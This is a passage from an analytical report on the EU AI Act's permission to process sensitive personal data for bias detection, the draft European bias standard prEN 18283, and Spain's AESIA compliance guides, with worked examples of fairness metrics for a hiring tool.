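The Act takes its definition of "special categories of personal data" from data protection law. Article 9 of the GDPR lists data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also lists genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not name disability, but information about it will usually be health data.

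Sex and age are not on the list in Article 9 of the GDPR, although discrimination law protects both. Discrimination law covers characteristics that should not affect how people are treated, while Article 9 covers facts that people may have good reason to keep private. Employers routinely record sex and age, and a provider that tests by either needs only an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR, such as a legitimate interest. The provider therefore cannot cite Article 9 as the reason its file contains no results for women or older applicants.

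Proxies can count as sensitive data too. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation, so Article 9 of the GDPR applied. By the same logic, a vendor that sorts applicants into ethnic groups by surname creates sensitive data, even though the surnames were already in the CVs. Country of birth is less clear, since a foreign birthplace alone reveals little about ethnic origin.

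### The six conditions

Article 4a(1), which the European Parliament and Council adopted with the Omnibus, applies to providers of high-risk systems. They may "exceptionally" process special categories of data, as far as this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct the biases that Article 10 requires them to look for. The GDPR's other rules still apply, and the provider must meet six further conditions:

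- (a) It cannot do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- (b) It limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- (c) It strictly controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with confidentiality obligations can see the data.
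- (d) It does not transmit or transfer the data to "other parties" or let them access it in any other way.
- (e) It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- (f) Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

*On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) applies the same conditions, then in Article 10(5), to a recruitment system. A company that uses ethnic origin to correct a bias in the system can reasonably assume that it complies if it meets all six conditions and the GDPR's other obligations. If it uses the data for something else, it breaks both the AI Act and the GDPR.

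The permission covers measuring and correcting bias. It does not allow a provider to treat applicants differently because of their ethnic origin, for instance by setting separate cut-off scores.

### Deployers and other AI systems

Article 4a(2) extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. An employer can use it to check a hiring tool it has bought, and a bank to check a credit model. As an example of systems that are not high-risk, recital 9 of the Omnibus cites tools that assess applications for public permits or licences, which can shut some groups out of public services.

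All six conditions also apply here. The processing must be strictly necessary to deal with biases likely to cause one of the three harms in Article 10: damage to health or safety, a negative impact on fundamental rights, or prohibited discrimination.

The paragraph ends by stating that it "does not create any obligation" to detect or correct bias. An employer that never tests its hiring tool by ethnic origin therefore does not breach Article 4a. But the sentence refers only to "this paragraph", so providers of high-risk systems still have their duty under Article 10.

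### How the standard of necessity changed

The permission has gone through four versions since 2021. *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025), a Dutch paper on the tension between discrimination law and data protection law, quotes the first version. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) sets out the third. The table draws on both.

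| Version | Who may use the data | Standard | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 proposal, Article 10(5) | Providers of high-risk systems | Strictly necessary | General safeguards, such as limits on re-use, pseudonymisation and encryption |
| 2024 Act, Article 10(5) | Providers of high-risk systems | Strictly necessary | The six conditions |
| November 2025 proposal, Article 4a | Providers and deployers of any AI system or model | "Necessary" for providers of high-risk systems, "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else | The six conditions |
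| Final text, Article 4a | Providers and deployers of any AI system or model | Strictly necessary for everyone | The six conditions |

The 2021 version did not require providers to try other data first, avoid sharing the sensitive data with other parties, or delete them by a particular point. Meding describes the 2024 version as an often overlooked example of the Act giving providers a right as well as burdens.

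The right in Article 10(5) was part of the high-risk rules, so after the postponement it would not have applied to hiring tools until December 2027. That would have been too late to be useful, because providers should have finished testing by then. Article 4a is in Chapter I, which already applies. According to recital 9, the aim is to let providers do this work lawfully while they prepare for the high-risk rules.

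### The joint opinion and the replies

*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supports in principle the wider permission that the Commission proposed. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. The two bodies reasoned that processing sensitive data creates risks for the people in the test, but undetected bias can harm everyone the system later assesses.

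They mainly asked to restore the strict necessity requirement for all providers and deployers. Outside the high-risk category, they wanted to limit the permission to cases where bias could have sufficiently serious effects, and asked for examples. They also criticised the proposal's statement that paragraph 1 "may apply" to other organisations, because it was unclear whether the legislators were extending a permission or a duty. They stressed that data protection authorities would be the first to supervise any processing under Article 4a.

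By February 2026, a revised draft from the Council's presidency had restored strict necessity. The replies of 21 governments, in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), show how divided they were:

- Sweden preferred "necessary", because the other safeguards already protected people and undetected bias might harm them more.
- France wanted to remove the new limits in paragraph 2, which in its view would prevent proactive work on bias in many applications.
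- Ireland, the Netherlands and Belgium repeated the authorities' request for examples or a fuller justification. Belgium also wanted a recital stating that organisations should try other technical solutions first.
- Poland proposed that organisations also delete the data once they no longer need them for the stated purpose.
- Portugal found the safeguards too vague and asked whether the Commission would issue guidelines on strict necessity.
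- Austria objected to enforcing a data protection rule through product safety law, which it said could have customs officers checking potentially any software. It wanted authorities under the GDPR framework to supervise the provision instead.

The data protection authorities got most of what they asked for. The final text requires strict necessity throughout, limits paragraph 2 to the three harms and includes the example of permits and licences. It keeps the word "may" but rules out a new duty. It leaves out Poland's addition and Austria's separate enforcement regime.

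The dispute over "strictly" probably matters less than it seems. Under every version since 2024, an organisation has had to show that other data would not work. The word mainly affects how many people's sensitive data the organisation may then use, which characteristics and for how long. France's objection also overlooked that the draft covered biases likely to lead to prohibited discrimination as well as those that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights.

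### Would other data do?

Suppose a vendor wants to know whether its CV-screening tool disadvantages ethnic minorities. Under condition (a), the vendor must first consider whether it can find out without using sensitive data.

The vendor can test for some bias with synthetic data, by writing pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. This doesn't require processing anyone's personal data. It shows whether names affect the scores, but not whether real minority applicants score lower because of their postcodes, foreign diplomas or gaps in employment, which is how indirect discrimination usually works. The vendor could generate artificial applicants with realistic combinations of these features, but someone would first have to learn from real data how the features relate to ethnic origin.

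Anonymised data have a similar limitation. A CV detailed enough for the tool to score will often identify its author, and removing those details changes what the tool is assessing. The vendor could score the full CVs and keep only an anonymous table of results by group, but it would still need to know each applicant's group to make the table.

Inferring ethnic origin from surnames avoids having to ask anyone, but it still produces sensitive data and can distort the result. Suppose the tool shortlists 50 percent of 800 majority applicants and 38 percent of 200 minority applicants, a gap of 12 points. Software that guesses from surnames labels 160 of the minority applicants correctly and mistakes 40 majority applicants for minority ones. If its errors are unrelated to the tool's decisions, the selection rate is 40.4 percent for the people it labels as minority and 49.4 percent for the rest.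 The gap now appears to be 9 points. In general:

measured gap = true gap × (share of minority labels that are correct + share of majority labels that are correct − 1)

Here that is 12 × (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 9. The vendor could use the formula to correct its result, but it would need the true ethnic origin of at least a sample of applicants to find the two shares. The correction also fails if the tool reacts to surnames. Minority applicants with majority-sounding names would then do better than other minority applicants, and a comparison by surname could exaggerate the gap.

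Guessing from photos is riskier because Article 5 bans systems that infer a person's race from biometric data. It exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric data sets, but the vendor would have to show that its collection of CV photos qualifies.

The vendor could sensibly test with paired CVs first and ask real applicants about their ethnic origin only if questions remain. It could probably justify relying on Article 4a for the second step, since the alternatives cannot reliably detect indirect disadvantage. Article 4a removes a legal obstacle for the vendor but does not oblige applicants to disclose anything, and those who most fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer.

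The vendor could also rely on explicit consent, a separate exception in Article 9 of the GDPR. Consent must be freely given, and a job applicant may worry that refusing will count against them. Consent is more convincing when volunteers take part in a test unconnected to a real job, as in the National Physical Laboratory's face-recognition test.

### Bringing in an outside auditor

Condition (d) makes independent testing difficult because the Act does not define "other parties". Under the GDPR, a contractor that processes data only on a company's instructions is not a "third party". If "other parties" has the same meaning, the vendor can hire an auditor on those terms. But the legislators used a different term, and they also prohibited other parties from accessing the data in any other way. A literal reading could rule out even an outside company that hosts the vendor's files, which is a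 good reason to think the narrower GDPR meaning is correct.

A cautious vendor can avoid the question by keeping the data where they are. The auditor writes the test, the vendor's authorised staff run it, and the auditor receives only the number of people in each group with each result. The auditor does not need access to the model's internals either. Ferrara describes a test that uses only applicants' features, their protected characteristics and the resulting ranking. It checks for differences between groups that remain after accounting for job-relevant features. However, the auditor has to trust the vendor's group labels.

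Alternatively, the auditor can recruit volunteers, submit their CVs to the tool and keep their details from the vendor. The auditor would probably need their explicit consent, because Article 4a covers only providers and deployers. Volunteers may also differ from real job applicants.

Employers face the same restriction, so an employer that asks applicants about their ethnic origin may not be able to pass the answers to the vendor, even though the vendor has the duty to test. The employer could instead run the vendor's test on its own computers and send back the totals.

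Many hiring tools also involve a third company. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines tools that use an outside developer's language model to read CVs and score applicants. The vendor of such a tool can obtain the scores first and match them with the group labels on its own systems, so it does not need to send applicants' ethnic origin to the model developer.

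### Deletion and continued monitoring

Condition (e) requires deletion once the provider has corrected the bias. Suppose the vendor finds a gap in March, changes the tool and repeats the test in May. It has to keep the group labels until May to check whether the change worked. The Act does not specify how small the gap must be, so it is harder to determine when the bias has been "corrected". If the first test finds no bias, the vendor can keep the data until the end of the retention period, because there is nothing to correct. Poland's proposal would have dealt with this case. The GDPR's general rule against keeping personal data longer than necessary has much the same effect.

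A provider must also monitor its system after the sale, because a tool that treats groups equally at first may stop doing so after it is retrained. Condition (e) prevents the provider from keeping the labels indefinitely in case it needs them again. The provider can keep the totals for each group, if the groups are large enough that nobody can be identified, and collect new data for the next test. This is more expensive than reusing an old test set, but the new data will better reflect current applicants.

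Providers keep the technical documentation, including test logs, for ten years. If the logs list each applicant's ethnic origin, the vendor has not deleted the data. If they contain only totals, an authority can check the arithmetic but cannot repeat the test or divide the groups differently. The vendor should therefore calculate results for intersectional groups before deleting the data.

Deleting the sensitive data is least effective when the vendor has used it to retrain the model, because the model may still contain traces of it. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* noted that the 2021 proposal did not explicitly address models leaking personal data, and condition (e) does not mention it either.

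### A permission among the quality criteria

Article 10(1) requires the data sets behind a high-risk system to meet certain "quality criteria". It refers to the rest of Article 10 and, since the Omnibus, to Article 4a(1) for these criteria. The reference to Article 4a(1) is odd because that provision is a permission, which a data set cannot meet. The 2024 version had the same problem, since it referred to paragraphs 2 to 5 and so included the permission in Article 10(5). None of the 21 governments commented on the wording in February 2026.

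The most natural interpretation is that a provider using sensitive data must meet the six conditions. If so, a provider that shares or keeps the data unlawfully would also breach a requirement for high-risk systems, and the market surveillance authority could act as well as the data protection authority.

Article 4a(1) is better read as a permission to use sensitive data than as a duty. It states that providers "may exceptionally" do so, and recital 9 describes it as a legal basis "authorising" them. The argument for a duty is that data sets must meet the criteria in Article 4a(1), so a provider must use sensitive data whenever this is strictly necessary to find bias. But a cross-reference is too weak a basis for requiring companies to collect data on people's religion or health.

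### Can a provider leave a group untested?

Before Article 4a, a provider could plausibly argue that data protection law prevented it from testing its system by ethnic origin, but that argument is now much weaker. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to prohibited discrimination, and ethnic origin is among the main grounds that EU law protects. Annex IV requires accuracy figures for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Neither provision exempts groups defined by sensitive characteristics.

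The provider's best counterargument is that Article 4a permits the processing "exceptionally", and the exception would become routine if every vendor of a hiring tool had to rely on it. But the processing can remain exceptional compared with the vendor's ordinary use of data, because it is a limited test on a limited number of people. Recital 9 also links the permission directly to the duty to look for bias, which suggests that the legislators expected providers to use the permission to do so.

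Sensitivity alone does not seem a sufficient reason to leave a group out. A provider should start with tests that need no sensitive data and, if these cannot answer the question, consider Article 4a. If it still cannot get usable results because too few people answer or the sample is too small, it should record what it tried and report the missing results as a data gap under Article 10(2)(h).

Disability will be one of the hardest cases. The European Disability Forum's *Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) lists the new permission first among the changes and warns that biased AI can harm disabled people. A single figure for all disabled people would reveal little, because the same tool can affect them differently. A CV-screening tool may penalise an applicant with dyslexia for spelling mistakes and one with a chronic illness for gaps in employment, while a wheelchair user's CV may contain nothing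 that lowers its score. Separate results for each disability would require more detailed health data about smaller groups, which would make strict necessity harder to show and the results less certain.

The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that the guidelines will cover bias detection and include concrete examples. Until they are published, a provider has to decide how much sensitive data it can justify using in a test. It also has to defend that decision to the data protection authority, which may ask why it collected so much, and to the market surveillance authority, which may ask why it tested so few groups.

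## The draft European standard on bias

A provider that may lawfully test with data on ethnic origin still has to choose a fairness metric, decide how many people to test and judge whether a gap between groups is too large. The Act leaves such details to harmonised standards. Two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC), are writing the standards for high-risk AI. Their members are national bodies such as Germany's DIN. In 2021, they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which is now drafting a standard on bias called prEN 18283 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard).

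### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first standardisation request in 2023, before the Act was final. In *Standardised bias?*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) quote its wording on data, which called for "procedures for detecting and addressing biases and potential for proxy discrimination". The current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request*, omits that phrase and, on data, requires only that the standards "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 10".

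Article 10 covers biases likely to lead to indirect discrimination, so by implication the standards still have to deal with proxies. But CEN and CENELEC no longer have an express instruction to do so. Bias is not among the ten subjects for standards listed in the request, and the closest is the "governance and quality of datasets".

Some of the request's general conditions affect bias more than the line on data does. Where applicable, standards must include testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". Any definition they give for a term the Act leaves undefined, such as bias, must not contradict the legislators' intent. CEN and CENELEC must also gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection. The request does not name a fairness metric, set a threshold or list the groups to test.

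A standard gains legal effect only when the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal, so a provider that followed the draft standard prEN 18283 today would gain no presumption of conformity. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission accepts that cited standards are part of EU law and that it must disclose them on request, but argues that drafts have no such status.

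Even after citation, the presumption will extend only to the requirements that the standard covers. Each standard has an Annex Z, which links its clauses to the Act and must identify any relevant requirements the standard leaves out. The presumption also applies only under the AI Act, so a rejected applicant could still bring a discrimination claim against an employer whose hiring tool fully met the standard.

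### Earlier international reports

JTC 21 could draw on a 2021 technical report on bias in AI by ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations. According to Smith (2023), in *Operationalising AI bias standards*, the report covers definitions, 23 types of bias, and ways to assess and treat them. The contents list of the European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), includes "requirements bias" among the human sources of unwanted bias. The heading suggests that bias can enter when people decide what a system should do, before they collect any data.

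CEN-CENELEC's later *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), also adopted from ISO/IEC, covers reducing bias in systems that sort cases into categories or predict numbers. A provider can use both documents as reference material, but neither creates a presumption of conformity. Davis and Schmidt add that the existing European documents on data and bias avoid directly addressing the nature of bias.

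The Commission's request allows JTC 21 to base harmonised standards on these international texts only if they are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. The Commission has rejected ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI, as a basis for the Act's quality management rules, partly because that standard uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act. An international report on bias has to suit countries with very different discrimination laws. As Davis and Schmidt point out, European standard-setters have EU fundamental rights law to guide them and do not need worldwide agreement.

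### What is public about prEN 18283

The project began on 5 November 2024, according to the listing in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which offers an English edition of the draft dated November 2026. Working Group 3 of JTC 21, which covers "engineering aspects", is drafting the standard. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that experts reviewed the draft at a three-day workshop in Delft in early January. They aimed to send it to the Commission by 15 June, before the public enquiry, in which national bodies vote and outsiders can comment.

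DIN's listing gives no enquiry dates for the bias draft. DIN's edition of the risk management draft is dated October 2026, but it came out on 11 September and was open for comment until 11 November. If the bias draft followed the same pattern, its German enquiry opened in October and closes in December.

The draft is not freely available. DIN sells it, and CEN and CENELEC rules restrict working documents to participating bodies. DIN charges at least 173.40 euros for the separate draft on risk management (DIN, 2026). *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses the January 2026 drafts but describes most of them only by their publicly known scope, because the content was confidential.

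The free listings of prEN 18283 give its title, its scope and the group responsible. They do not show how the draft defines bias, which fairness metrics it includes, whether it sets a minimum sample size or what steps a provider must follow. The title includes the phrase "concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias", so the draft should contain requirements as well as advice.

The draft standard covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, as well as bias from algorithmic factors such as design choices. This is wider than the narrow reading of Article 10, under which a provider examines only its data. For example, the draft would cover a lender's choice of a cut-off score that rejects most recent migrants. A standard cannot extend the law, but a provider that followed this one would probably have to check such choices.

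### Unwanted by whom?

According to DIN's listing, the draft's scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", measured against their own specification of what the system should do. The draft needs some such qualifier because every useful classifier treats people differently. A triage system may rightly rate chest pain as more urgent in older patients, and a hospital could not use a standard that treated this as a fault.

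But companies write their own specifications. The hiring tool that shortlists 50 percent of group A and 38 percent of group B finds 80 percent of the suitable applicants in each. If the vendor's specification requires the lower selection rate to be at least four-fifths of the higher one, the tool has an unwanted bias, because the ratio is 0.76. If the specification instead requires true positive rates within five percentage points of each other, the tool has no unwanted bias.

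Many specifications may not mention groups. ETUC paraphrases the scope as covering bias that is "not intended", which would include a gap between groups that nobody had thought about. The official wording is less clear, because a specification that doesn't mention groups doesn't define any gap between them as unwanted.

A company can also knowingly accept that a tool disadvantages a group. For example, an employer might ask for a tool that deducts points for career breaks, aware that this will lower women's scores. Read literally, the phrase does not cover this result, because the employer wanted the rule and accepted its effect. The rule could still be indirect discrimination under equality law.

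Standard-setters can define bias without referring to the company's wishes. A proposed ISO/IEC specification for healthcare, which ETUC describes in the same newsletter, starts from the effect on patients. It concerns models whose lower accuracy or different impact may unfairly disadvantage certain demographic groups.

The word "and" in "AI Provider and AI Deployer" also causes a problem when the two disagree. A vendor may want equal selection rates, while its customer wants a tool that copies its recruiters' choices. It is unclear whether a gap that only the vendor objects to is "unwanted". The vendor usually writes its specification before it knows who the customer is, and a small employer may never write one.

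The rest of the scope limits how much a provider can exclude. It "includes" unwanted bias, so it may cover other bias too, and it uses the term "in the context of the AI Act", where the three harms in Article 10 do not depend on what a provider wants. If the final standard covered only unwanted bias, its Annex Z would have to state that the rest of the duty is not covered, and the presumption of conformity would not extend to that part. The Commission will also check that the standard is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, though a provider could reply that a choice it has explained in writing is not arbitrary.

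The scope's public wording therefore does not settle what counts as bias, and leaves much of that choice to the company, within the limits of Article 10. The standard could still be useful if it regulated how the company chooses. It could require the specification to name the groups, the metric and the largest acceptable gap before testing begins, which would fit the duty in Article 9(8) to set metrics and thresholds beforehand. A company could not then find a 12-point gap and write a specification that allows 15 points. If the draft lets companies leave groups out of the specification altogether, it will add little to the Act.

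### How the other standards divide the work

CEN and CENELEC have spread the high-risk requirements over several documents. The table shows those most relevant to group-specific performance. The third column is an inference from the documents' public scopes, which do not mention group figures.

| Document | Subject | Likely role in group-specific performance |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18283 | Bias in data and models | How to measure and treat gaps between groups |
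| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | Whether the data represents each group well enough |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | How a provider decides that a remaining gap is acceptable |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | What the instructions for use disclose |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Which accuracy metrics a provider chooses and declares |
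| EN 18286 | Quality management | Whether the provider has procedures for producing its technical documentation |

The data set draft defines metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. It may leave the examination of bias to the bias draft. Under the Commission's request, a standard that depends on another must state this and cannot be presented as covering the legal requirements that the other covers. If the examination of bias is left to the bias draft and the Commission cites the data set standard first, a provider that follows the data set standard would still have no presumption of conformity for its examination of bias.

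The risk management draft also leaves providers to decide how much risk is acceptable. According to the scope listed in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard does not specify acceptable levels. A benefits office therefore could not use it to determine whether a gap measured under the bias standard is too large. If the bias standard sets no threshold either, the provider will have to decide.

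No separate standard will govern the technical documentation. The European Commission instructed CEN and CENELEC to cover Article 11 in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management. That standard, EN 18286, is finished. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. A quality management standard can require a company to assign someone to write the documentation and keep it up to date, but it is unlikely to explain how to calculate accuracy for older applicants. The drafts on bias and accuracy are more likely to explain that.

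The request itself defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed. It adds that this should not be confused with "statistical accuracy", which is only one possible metric. The definition applies to the standards on Article 15. If providers also used it for Annex IV, they could hardly report only the share of correct decisions as the "degrees of accuracy" for groups.

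The transparency draft is the natural place to explain when group figures are "appropriate" in the instructions for use. A vendor that wants to publish one true positive rate for women over 50 may therefore need four documents: the bias draft for the metric, the data set draft for the test sample, the accuracy draft for the declaration and the transparency draft for the disclosure. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, its main criticisms included how they fitted together and the level of detail in the technical requirements. JTC 21 is preparing an overview, but StandICT.eu's *prCEN/CLC/TR 18347 Overview and architecture of standards* describes it as purely informative, with no guidance or requirements.

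### Can a standards committee settle what is fair?

The choice between equal selection rates and equal error rates determines who bears a system's mistakes, and critics doubt that a technical committee should make it. Davis and Schmidt describe a dilemma that other scholars have raised. CEN and CENELEC arguably lack the legitimacy to answer such questions themselves, but they may never find consensus among groups with opposing interests, because researchers have not agreed on how to detect and reduce bias either. Their standard could end up too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of systems it covers.

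The legal scholar Karen Yeung and the consultant Patricia Shaw accept that the European standard-setting process works well for making products compatible and setting minimum levels of health and safety. But they argue in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* that it has serious shortcomings for fundamental rights, with too little public scrutiny and accountability. Choosing a fairness metric, unlike testing whether a plug overheats, requires engineers to take sides in a political dispute.

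*Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, argues that the tech industry dominates the committees and writes the rules for its own products in private. The group, whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, wants the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open the committees' minutes and working documents to the public.

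The Commission replies that industry's role is "central" because standards need people with technical skills and industry experience, and because companies are their main users. It also cites a spring 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. Organisations representing small businesses, consumers, trade unions and environmental groups all follow the work.

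The survey is weaker evidence than the Commission suggests. ETUC reports 146 responses from 195 eligible participants and warns that they may not be representative. If 74 respondents came from outside industry and all non-respondents came from industry, 38 percent of eligible participants would be from outside industry. A headcount also doesn't measure influence, since a large company can pay several people to follow every meeting. The Commission has no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

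CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes participation in JTC 21 as the widest ever in European AI standardisation and cites a task group on inclusiveness that runs workshops and surveys. This reasonably answers the charge of exclusion, but it does not show that the participants have expertise in discrimination law.

The Commission's stronger argument is that public authorities keep control of the outcome. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, although they don't draft or vote. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and Parliament or a member state can object to one after citation. But the Commission also maintains that it cannot interfere in the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. The critics dispute whether a fairness metric counts as technical content. If JTC 21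 treats the choice of metric as a legal matter and the Commission treats it as a technical one, neither may take responsibility for it.

Davis and Schmidt concede that it is easier to criticise the legislators for delegating these questions than to find an alternative within the Act's framework. Developing the standards more openly would be a modest improvement that needs no new theory of fairness. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to take steps towards this, though she cannot compel it to act (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The standardisation rules may change anyway, since the Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation, according to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026).

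### Skipping the final vote

A European standard normally goes through two rounds of voting. In the first, the public enquiry, national bodies vote on a draft and submit comments. The committee then revises the text, and the national bodies approve or reject it in a formal vote.

The request set a deadline of 31 August 2025 for all the standards, and CEN and CENELEC missed it. In October 2025, their technical boards adopted what they called exceptional measures. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would give final comments. If a draft then passed its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without the formal vote. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

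prEN 18283 is very probably one of the six drafts under the faster procedure. CEN-CENELEC did not name the six in its announcement, but Nannini and colleagues list exactly six main drafts that had not reached public enquiry by early 2026, and prEN 18283 is among them.

The organisations defend the decision as a temporary response to urgent demand and stress that the enquiry remains open to everyone. However, comments on a successful draft will be addressed only in the next version. Suppose an equality body objects to the phrase about "unwanted" bias and most national bodies vote in favour of the draft. The first edition would keep the phrase, and the Commission could cite that edition. To change the phrase in that edition, the equality body would have to persuade enough national bodies to vote against the whole draft, including the parts the equality body supports.

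Providers could still get a standard in time if the vote is negative. The quality management draft failed its enquiry in January 2026, after receiving 1,288 comments, yet the Commission cited the revised standard in the Official Journal less than nine months later. If the bias draft failed in December 2026 and took as long to repair, the Commission could cite it around September 2027, three months before the rules for hiring and credit apply. That would still be late for a vendor that has to design tests, recruit participants and write documentation. The Commission's request also expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission would presumably have to extend or replace it.

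The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications at that stage, but could issue guidance to fill gaps caused by the delay. Until the Commission cites a standard on bias, providers have to describe their own solution in the technical documentation. They can list the ISO/IEC documents among the specifications they used, but they will have to defend their choice of groups, metric and acceptable gap.

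## Spain's compliance guides and other official guidance

Until the Commission cites a standard on bias, providers can consult official guidance. In December 2025, Spain published 16 guides to the high-risk rules. Those on data, accuracy, transparency and technical documentation are most relevant to how a system treats different groups.

The guides came out of a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies test their systems against the rules before selling them. According to AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), Spanish companies entered twelve high-risk systems from six sectors, including employment, biometrics and healthcare products. The companies went through simulated conformity assessments, and the tests covered demographic bias and error rates. Spain's state secretariat for digitalisation and AI led the work, with AESIA and other supervisory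 authorities. The companies, technical consultants and a group of expert advisers also contributed to the guides.

The guides are for companies of any size that develop or use high-risk AI. They are not binding, so following them creates no presumption of conformity, though a Spanish provider could at least tell its supervisor that it had followed the supervisor's own advice. The guides may also matter outside Spain, since AESIA's *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act* states that they will "provide a basis for the Commission's working group" that is drawing up European guides. AESIA's *Manual de checklist de guías de requisitos* states that the sandbox also aimed to influence European standards.

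### Bias as imbalance

The Act does not define bias, but AESIA's (2025) guide on data governance does. It describes bias as a potential systematic error caused by an imbalance in the data, where some elements are overrepresented or carry too much weight. Its main example is a system that helps a company decide whom to promote. If the company trains the system on records of managers from 1900 to 2000, nearly all the successful promotions in the data will be of men, and the system may recommend only men.

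AESIA adds that these records are not incorrect and simply contain an imbalance. This overlooks the possibility that the company passed over women who deserved promotion. In that case the files contain label bias, which adding more women's files from the same period would not correct. An annex to the guide does list labelling among the sources of bias, along with missing data and human prejudice, but a reader who relies on the definition will look mainly at each group's share of the data.

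AESIA says that whether the company should correct the imbalance depends on the context, since bias is not always harmful. That is true in general, but EU law prohibits sex discrimination in promotion, and Article 10(2)(g) requires appropriate measures against biases likely to lead to such discrimination. The company must therefore act, though it can choose which measures to take.

The guide probably misses this because part of its commentary follows an older version of the Act. It reprints the final Article 10 in full, but its summary describes point (g) as finding and filling gaps in the data. That was point (g) in the 2021 proposal, which contained no duty to act on bias. The guide's index also refers readers to the chapter on data quality for point (g), instead of the one on bias.

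The advice on sensitive data has the same problem. AESIA tells providers to anonymise such data, even if the results become less precise, unless this would "significantly" affect the search for bias. The word "significantly" comes from the 2021 proposal. Under the final text, the test is whether the provider can detect and correct bias effectively with other data, which makes it easier for a provider to argue that anonymised CVs are not good enough.

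The sandbox could not test this permission either, because the relevant part of the Act did not apply yet. Participants that wanted to use data on ethnic origin or health had to find another legal basis. Article 4a has since removed that obstacle, and AESIA has promised to update the guides to reflect the Omnibus.

### Metrics without limits

The data guide is more helpful on measurement. It gives formulas for equalised odds, equal opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality, and recommends checking the counts of true and false positives and negatives, because a single metric can mislead. It also warns that testing broad groups separately can miss bias against an intersectional group. Most of this material comes from the 2021 ISO/IEC report on bias.

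AESIA (2025) also lists six metrics for discriminatory impacts in its guide on technical documentation. It attributes them to the data guide, but the list there is different. The table applies the six metrics to the hiring tool that shortlists 50 percent of group A and 38 percent of group B, with equal error rates. The documentation guide gives no formulas, so the second column uses the usual definitions.

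| Metric in the documentation guide | Usual definition | Result for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Parity difference | Selection rate of group B minus that of group A | −12 percentage points |
| Disparate impact | Selection rate of group B divided by that of group A | 0.76 |
| Disparity in results | No standard definition | Cannot be calculated |
| Difference in indicator traits in the predicted values | No standard definition | Cannot be calculated |
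| Equal opportunity difference | Difference in true positive rates | 0 |
| Average odds difference | Average of the differences in true and false positive rates | 0 |

The guide tells the provider to state "the metric selected", in the singular. A provider could therefore follow the guide by reporting either a gap of zero on equal opportunity or a gap of 12 points on parity. Annex IV is stricter because it requires all the test reports.

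The last metric can be zero even when a tool is clearly more accurate for one group than another. Suppose a tool finds 90 percent of suitable applicants in one group and 80 percent in another, and wrongly shortlists 10 percent of unsuitable applicants in the first and 20 percent in the second. The differences are plus 10 and minus 10 percentage points, which average to zero. Equalised odds, which the data guide defines correctly, would show both gaps.

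Neither guide gives a number for an acceptable gap. According to the data guide, a system could count as impartial if the differences between groups are within a "sufficiently small delta". The guide leaves the limits to stakeholders, who may set maximum rates of false positives and false negatives before testing. AESIA interprets "stakeholders" broadly, advising developers to consult the people the system affects and cautioning that one employee from a minority can't speak for everyone in it. This advice is useful for deciding whom to involve, but not for choosing a figure.

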